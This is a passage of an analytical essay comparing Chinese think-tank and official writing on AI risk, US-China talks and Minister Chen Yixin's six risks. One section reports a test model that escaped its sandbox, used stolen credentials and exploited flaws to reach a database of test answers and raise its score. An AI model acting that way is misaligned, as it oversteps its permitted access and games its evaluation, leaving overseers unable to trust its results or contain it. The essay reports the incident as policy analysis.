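Li Zheng was writing for the general public in these years. *Navigating the Complex World of AI* (Li Zheng, 2024), an English column on China-US Focus of 9 January 2024, discusses the San Francisco summit of November 2023, where Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to work towards government talks on AI. Li Zheng writes that Washington believes the two countries can cooperate on AI while remaining rivals, as they did on climate change and cyber security. Li Zheng thinks AI is too different from those issues for this to be easy.

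In the near term, nobody can measure AI's risks and benefits reliably, and no country can accept falling behind. Governments therefore put the benefits first and resist binding rules, so other countries will not press China and the United States very hard to cooperate. In the medium term, Li Zheng expects AI to spread through open-source software, whose code anyone can use and change. An international elite of engineers would then have more direct influence than states or companies, and dangers would be harder to trace to their source.

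Li Zheng cites a United Nations advisory body's conclusion that it is impossible to list every AI risk. In the long term, Li warns, a sudden breakthrough could take every regulator by surprise. AI might then escape control and turn against human society, and all its benefits would be "instantly zero".

Li Zheng wants the two governments to discuss risks by time horizon and level, give priority to the strategic ones, and lead a global agenda on them. Li Zheng also wants scientists, academics and think tanks to hold their own talks and do research together. In the column, Li Zheng makes specific demands only of Washington, asking it to accept that AI's most important risks do not come from international competition, stop denying other countries the right to develop AI, and avoid splitting the world's technology into separate systems. Li Zheng argues that a split could leave some lines of development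 unsupervised.

That last point is the best argument in the column, because regulators cannot watch work they have no contact with. The claim about competition is weaker. If fear of falling behind makes governments neglect risks, as Li Zheng argues, then competition is one of the causes of those risks. The forecast about open source also fits badly with the complaint about export controls. Advanced chips matter most to the companies and states that can afford huge training runs, and they would matter less if scattered engineers steered AI. Li Zheng is right that export controls cannot eliminate strategic risks, but does not consider that they might still delay some of them.

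### What Chinese readers got

Two of Li Zheng's Chinese commentaries from 2023, both in the *Global Times*, allow a comparison. Their author notes identify Li Zheng as assistant to the director of CICIR's Institute of American Studies, a post that the English column leaves vague.

The earlier commentary appeared on 3 June 2023 as the last part of *AI会灭绝人类* (2023) ("Will AI Wipe Out Humanity?"), after contributions by Zeng Yi, a Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher, and Chen Jie, a cyber security company's chief scientist. Leading AI executives had just signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng Yi, who had signed it too, proposed a global AI security committee of all countries. Li Zheng wrote mostly about society at home and described four "structural" risks:

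- Language models improve at least a hundredfold every year and a half, faster than society can follow. (This may be true of computing power, but hardly of usefulness.)
- Generative AI threatens low and mid-level office jobs, and the few jobs it creates require a lot of knowledge.
- Criminals can use convincing fakes for fraud, and mass-produced falsehoods could drown out "real, mainstream, authoritative" voices.
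- Investors are pushing companies towards quick profits, and some firms use AI as a cover for collecting sensitive personal data.

Li Zheng concluded that ethical guidelines were not enough and that AI needed compulsory rules, which governments should keep strengthening. Li also argued that companies should help pay for public education in AI skills.

The other commentary, *人工智能的竞争将围绕三个层面展开* (2023) ("Competition over AI Will Unfold on Three Levels"), dates from 1 December, less than six weeks before the English column. Li Zheng declared that the world's "honeymoon" with AI was over and an age of competition had begun. States would compete with each other, companies with rivals and with their own workers, and algorithms with human thought. On the third level, AI's speed and imitation could mask its weaknesses and so mislead people's judgement and feelings. Li Zheng argued that the industry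 could not solve these problems itself, so the state had to act as "gatekeeper" (看门人). The commentary ended by calling communication between China and the United States especially important.

Both audiences got the same warnings and the same call for talks, but different arguments about what to do. Chinese readers were told that AI needs a stronger state, while American readers were told that governments and companies cannot manage AI alone and that Washington should loosen its controls. Li Zheng could consistently hold both views, since a government can be strict at home and still want open exchange abroad. The English column omits jobs, investors and the fate of "authoritative" voices, the last being the point closest to ideological security. None of the three texts mentions the holistic national security concept, although Li Zheng's earlier analysis of AI reportedly started from it.

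Li Zheng may simply have written about what each audience could influence. Three short commentaries are too few to establish a coordinated message, and editors often choose the subject.

Li Zheng wanted the talks to centre on the gravest strategic dangers, but other Chinese experts had different priorities. In *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, Tsinghua University researchers expected more from subjects such as AI's social effects and its use against crime and terrorism than from defence.

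The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 and discussed technological risks and global governance (Sun, 2026, *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*). That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls this their first substantive joint statement on AI's dangers to national security. The agreement was closer to Li Zheng's priorities than to Tsinghua's, though it covered a decision that leaders already controlled and did not address sudden breakthroughs. The Geneva meeting remained the only official one on AI for more than two years, as Xiao Qian (2026) of Tsinghua pointed out in *Foreign Policy*.

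## 2025 and 2026: US-China rivalry, AI hacking and the security minister's six risks

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, a plan to combine the American government's scientific data, its national laboratories' computers and automated experimental facilities in one platform for AI-assisted research. Its targets include nuclear fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. The Trump administration compared the plan to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Sixteen days later Li Yan (2025) rejected the comparison in *America's Genesis Mission*, an English column for China-US Focus.

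The byline lists Li Yan as director of CICIR's Institute of Sci-Tech and Cyber Security Studies, which also appears on the 2024 article about AI and national security, so the two texts are almost certainly by the same author. The column is good evidence of Li Yan's views, or at least of the views Li Yan wanted foreign readers to see.

### Li Yan on the Manhattan Project

Li Yan attributes the Manhattan Project's success to the special conditions of the Second World War. The United States and its allies had one enemy, a clear goal and complete secrecy. They could concentrate resources on a defined set of physics and engineering problems, and they needed only one breakthrough.

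AI has no such finish line. Li Yan says it advances through constant improvement of data, algorithms and computing power, and its value comes from use across society. Technology, talent and money move between countries, so no government can monopolise AI. Li Yan calls the competition a "protracted war", an expression Chinese readers know from Mao's 1938 lectures on how China could outlast Japan.

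Li Yan also sees three practical obstacles to the Genesis Mission. The Trump administration has cut federal research funding and has limited time left in office. The computing will strain an old power grid, although one aim of the plan is to solve energy problems. And government agencies, laboratories, universities and technology companies will be reluctant to share their data and intellectual property.

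These obstacles are real, but the historical argument is too simple. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of enriching uranium and two bomb designs at once because nobody knew which would work. Its uncertainty was closer to that of AI research than Li Yan allows. Li Yan also describes the Genesis Mission as an attempt to centrally control the whole course of AI discovery, which doesn't fit the column's own account of a partnership with private companies.

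In a smaller slip, Li Yan makes two claims that can hardly both be true: that Trump's order names no specific country, and that it acknowledges that American science is behind China's.

### The dispute over nuclear analogies

Li Yan rejects the nuclear bomb as a model for building AI. Earlier that year, Su Ruolin (苏若林) and Jia Kai (贾开) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University had argued against using it as a model for controlling AI, in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025) ("Getting Past the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy"). Several prominent figures had drawn on nuclear controls in their proposals for AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wanted to restrict the spread of frontier AI as governments restrict nuclear technology. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison looked to nuclear arms control for ways to prevent an AI arms race. In July 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for an AI regulator modelled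 on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Su and Jia think such proposals rest on two errors. One, which they call the "disruptive technology" error, is to group AI with nuclear technology because each stands out from the other technologies of its time. But two outliers need not resemble each other, and nuclear technology came from secret laboratories and has a few fixed uses, while AI grew largely through shared code and gains its value from wide use. Denis Hayes, an organiser of the first Earth Day, argued that nuclear power needs a central authority while solar power suits looser organisation. Su and Jia borrow this idea and think AI is more like solar power.

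The risks also differ. A nuclear regulator knows what the danger is but not where it lies, which Su and Jia call "information asymmetry". With AI, neither regulators nor companies can say in advance what the danger will be. Su and Jia call this "shared ignorance" (共同无知).

The "Cold War" error is to treat the US-China rivalry as if it were the US-Soviet one. The Cold War blocs hardly traded with each other, but the Chinese and American economies depend on each other, and many other countries and organisations now help govern AI. Nuclear controls also work by tracking scarce materials such as uranium and plutonium. Su and Jia say AI regulators have to deal with algorithms, data and chips, which are harder to contain.

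Su and Jia apply this to the export framework that the United States issued in January 2025, which they say closed off advanced chips, cloud computing and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to China, Russia and North Korea. The Trump administration dropped the framework that May. Su and Jia expect a blockade to make its target look for substitutes faster, and their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. They concede that DeepSeek may not prove China has broken through the controls, but they believe open release makes controls ineffective anyway.

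The solar comparison fits using open models better than building frontier ones. Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, which few companies can make or afford. Chips are probably the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. Su and Jia partly admit this when they say that regulators should control the components through which AI spreads, rather than its final uses. That is fairly close to the reasoning behind export controls. "Shared ignorance" describes AI's risks better, but it isn't necessarily an argument against strict control. If nobody can predict what a system will do, there may be good reason to release it slowly.

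Su and Jia also fear that the nuclear analogy will "securitize" AI. They use 安全化, Li Yan's word from 2024, but in the Western sense and as a criticism. They argue that once people see a technology as a security matter, research moves into secret projects with few participants, the case against open source grows stronger, and AI takes resources from whatever technology might matter next. They want scholars to "desecuritize" AI and reassure the public with milder comparisons, such as to electricity, the internet or food safety. They say American hawks promote the Cold War comparison to win support for a hard line on China, but they don't ask whether Chinese officials might also gain from describing AI as a threat.

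Li Yan agrees with them that chip controls have not held China back, and also cites DeepSeek. But the column is about who will win the competition and contains almost nothing on what AI might do wrong.

### A model that broke out of its test

On 5 August 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV News described a concrete case in *警惕AI“自作主张”* ("Beware of AI 'Acting on Its Own'"), together with a safety notice that the Ministry of State Security issued that day.

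In July OpenAI had tested the hacking ability of a model called GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers switched off some of its safeguards and put it in a "sandbox", a computing environment cut off from the internet. To raise its score, the model found a previously unknown flaw in the test environment and used it to get online. It inferred that Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, probably held data related to the test. It then used stolen credentials and further flaws to break into the database that contained the answers. The operation took tens of thousands of automated steps, with no human instructions.

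The CCTV News report attributes part of the danger to closed models, which are "black boxes" to their users. That explanation is weak here, since OpenAI was testing its own model. The report is more convincing on why defence is difficult. An attack that a model improvises has no fixed pattern for security software to recognise, and the model may treat safety rules as obstacles to completing its task.

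The ministry's advice was much narrower. It told citizens not to use foreign AI tools of unknown origin, not to give chatbots their identity numbers and not to trust unverified content. It told officials to keep classified files away from online AI services. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but they would not have stopped the model from breaking out.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, addressed the same problem on 1 September. Wang Lihong (王丽宏), a deputy head of its cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five risks, which CCTV News reported in *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). One was that leaps in AI's abilities were overturning the usual cybersecurity methods and creating a danger of "extreme loss of control" (极端失控). Wang cited models that had escaped from sandboxes and attacked real systems. The other risks were AI's inherent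 unreliability, insecure "agents" (programs that carry out tasks instead of just answering questions), misuse, and "technological hegemony".

No confirmed text shows what CICIR's researchers thought of these events. That doesn't mean they ignored the subject, since some of the institute's work goes only to government readers. CICIR took part in a forum on AI and international security at Tsinghua University on 14 January 2026, where nearly 30 experts discussed military AI, the use of AI by terrorists and criminals, and possible international rules. The host, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, attributes no view to CICIR in its summary of the forum (2026).

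### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin (陈一新), the minister of state security and secretary of the ministry's Party committee, published a signed essay on AI in 中国网信, the Cyberspace Administration's magazine. The news outlet Caixin reported it the same evening in *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026). The ministry has close ties to CICIR, but Chen is not a CICIR author.

Chen begins by calling AI the main arena of global technological competition and telling readers to carry out the holistic national security concept (English translation by David Cowhig, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026). Chen then sets out eight points from Xi Jinping's statements on AI, including that China must make full use of its "new system" for mobilising resources nationwide.

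This fits badly with Li Yan's column, in which Li Yan told American readers that central direction suits AI poorly. If that is right, the objection applies to Beijing too. Chinese officials could reply that they mobilise money and chips while leaving the methods to companies, but then the same defence would apply to the Genesis Mission.

The finance site JRJ carried the six risks in Chinese in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026):

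- Political security: By June 2026 more than 500 million people in China used AI products, and daily use exceeded 140 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). "Hostile forces" use deepfakes, generated text and automated commenters to mass-produce political rumours cheaply and stir up hostility. Chen calls this "cognitive war" and a direct threat to political, institutional and ideological security.
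- Cyber attack: Chen takes two recent American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which finding software flaws becomes an industry and AI fights AI. Some countries and organisations can now find flaws in bulk, link them into a route of attack and complete complex hacking tasks.
- Espionage and leaks: Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information. Chinese users also send sensitive data abroad through foreign AI products. Open-source agents such as "Lobster" (龙虾), the Chinese nickname for OpenClaw, may let outsiders take control of a device remotely.
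- Technological monopoly: Certain countries use blacklists, export controls, industry standards and closed models to hold others back, and justify this as protecting national security.
- Social governance: Opaque algorithms and "poisoned" training data can magnify existing prejudice. It is hard to say who is responsible for an automated decision, and laws and ethical rules lag behind the technology.
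- Warfare: The side whose algorithms see, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative. Chen cites the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel, where AI helped to combine intelligence, support decisions, identify targets, assist combat and shape opinion.

The two large figures under political security show how many people use AI but don't measure the political harm it does. Chen gives no figures for fakes or influence campaigns. The evidence for the cyber risk is more specific, but a model that finds flaws quickly can also help a system's owners repair them. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on who gets such a model first and how fast owners install repairs.

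According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen's proposals include closer coordination between government departments, stricter security reviews, and a supervision platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning. Chen also wants more research on chips and software, and laws specific to AI. Li Yan called for this sort of monitoring capability in general terms in a 2024 article. To be useful, the platform would need rules on which warnings matter and who must act on them.

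### The six risks beside CICIR's writings

The known CICIR writings touch on most of the same subjects, but Chen Yixin often identifies a different danger or a different culprit.

| Chen Yixin's risk | What CICIR authors had written | What Chen Yixin adds |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Li Zheng feared in 2023 that mass-produced falsehoods would drown out "authoritative" voices | Hostile forces waging "cognitive war" on the political system |
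| Cyber attack | Feng Yujun and CICIR's Chen Yu treated cyber war and AI as separate areas of competition | Models that find flaws and attack automatically, with two American examples |
| Espionage and leaks | Feng and Chen Yu mentioned an American search for missile launchers; Li Zheng warned of firms collecting personal data | Foreign spies using AI, careless users and insecure agents |
| Technological monopoly | Li Zheng opposed splitting the world's technology in two; Li Yan thought chip controls were not enough to stop China | Closed models and industry standards as further means of exclusion |
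| Social governance | Li Zheng wrote that AI was outpacing society and needed compulsory rules | Poisoned data and unclear responsibility for automated decisions |
| Warfare | Feng and Chen Yu put AI last among five areas of competition | AI in a "key role", with a recent war as the example |

The clearest common theme is the complaint about American technology controls, but its two most recent versions differ in emphasis. Li Yan told foreign readers that China had made great progress despite the controls. Chen Yixin told Chinese officials that the controls severely limit access to technology and split the industry's supply chains. Both can be right, because a country can advance quickly and still suffer badly from being cut off. Each version also suits its audience, since Americans may drop controls they believe are failing, and Chinese officials may spend more on domestic chips if they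 believe the controls hurt.

Of the six risks, the cyber risk is the newest compared with CICIR's known texts, but it was not new in Chinese writing generally. In 2021, Fang Binxing's team of engineers warned of automated attacks and malware that selects its own targets.

The six risks leave out several concerns that CICIR authors raised. Li Zheng worried about office jobs and about investors pushing companies towards quick profits. Feng and Chen Yu wanted binding arms-control treaties and more openness about China's own forces. Li Zheng also wanted Washington and Beijing to discuss the gravest dangers. China Daily reports only a general call from the minister for fair and open international rules, although Xi and Trump had agreed in May to start a government dialogue on AI, according to People's Daily Online's *AI for good major countries should shoulder their responsibility* (2026).

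The most striking omission from Chen Yixin's six risks is loss of human control. Li Zheng had warned in January 2024 that AI might escape control and turn against human society, and the ministry had issued its notice about the OpenAI incident less than six weeks before Chen set out the risks. One likely reason for the omission is that the ministry's job is to catch spies and other enemies, and a model that breaks out of a test by itself has no foreign backer to find. All of the six risks except social governance involve a human opponent.

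### Why the overlap does not show influence

Chen Yixin and CICIR's researchers work from the same doctrine and its list of security fields. Any author who considers what AI might do to each field will produce a list much like Chen's, so the overlap does not show that CICIR supplied the minister's ideas.

Wang Lihong's five risks, which CCTV News reported twelve days before Chen Yixin's essay appeared, match the essay more closely than any known CICIR text does. Both officials mention models that find software flaws, the OpenClaw agent, opaque algorithms and export controls. Wang also covers lost jobs, dangerous biology and loss of control, while Chen covers espionage and war. The differences reflect the duties of their two agencies. Shared doctrine and the year's news are enough to explain the similarities, so they don't show that Wang influenced Chen. The looser match with CICIR's texts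 is even weaker evidence that the institute influenced him.

Li Yan's 2024 article made building capability the final aim of security work on AI, and Caixin summarises Chen Yixin's essay as a call to modernise China's national security "system and capability". The similar wording does not show that Chen borrowed from Li. Caixin's summary refers to the new five-year plan, and the Party had used the same words at its 2022 congress, two years before Li's article.

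An unusual argument that appeared first in a CICIR text and then in the essay, with no earlier Party source, would be better evidence. It would still leave some doubt, because the ministry can pass ideas to the institute's researchers as easily as it can get ideas from them.
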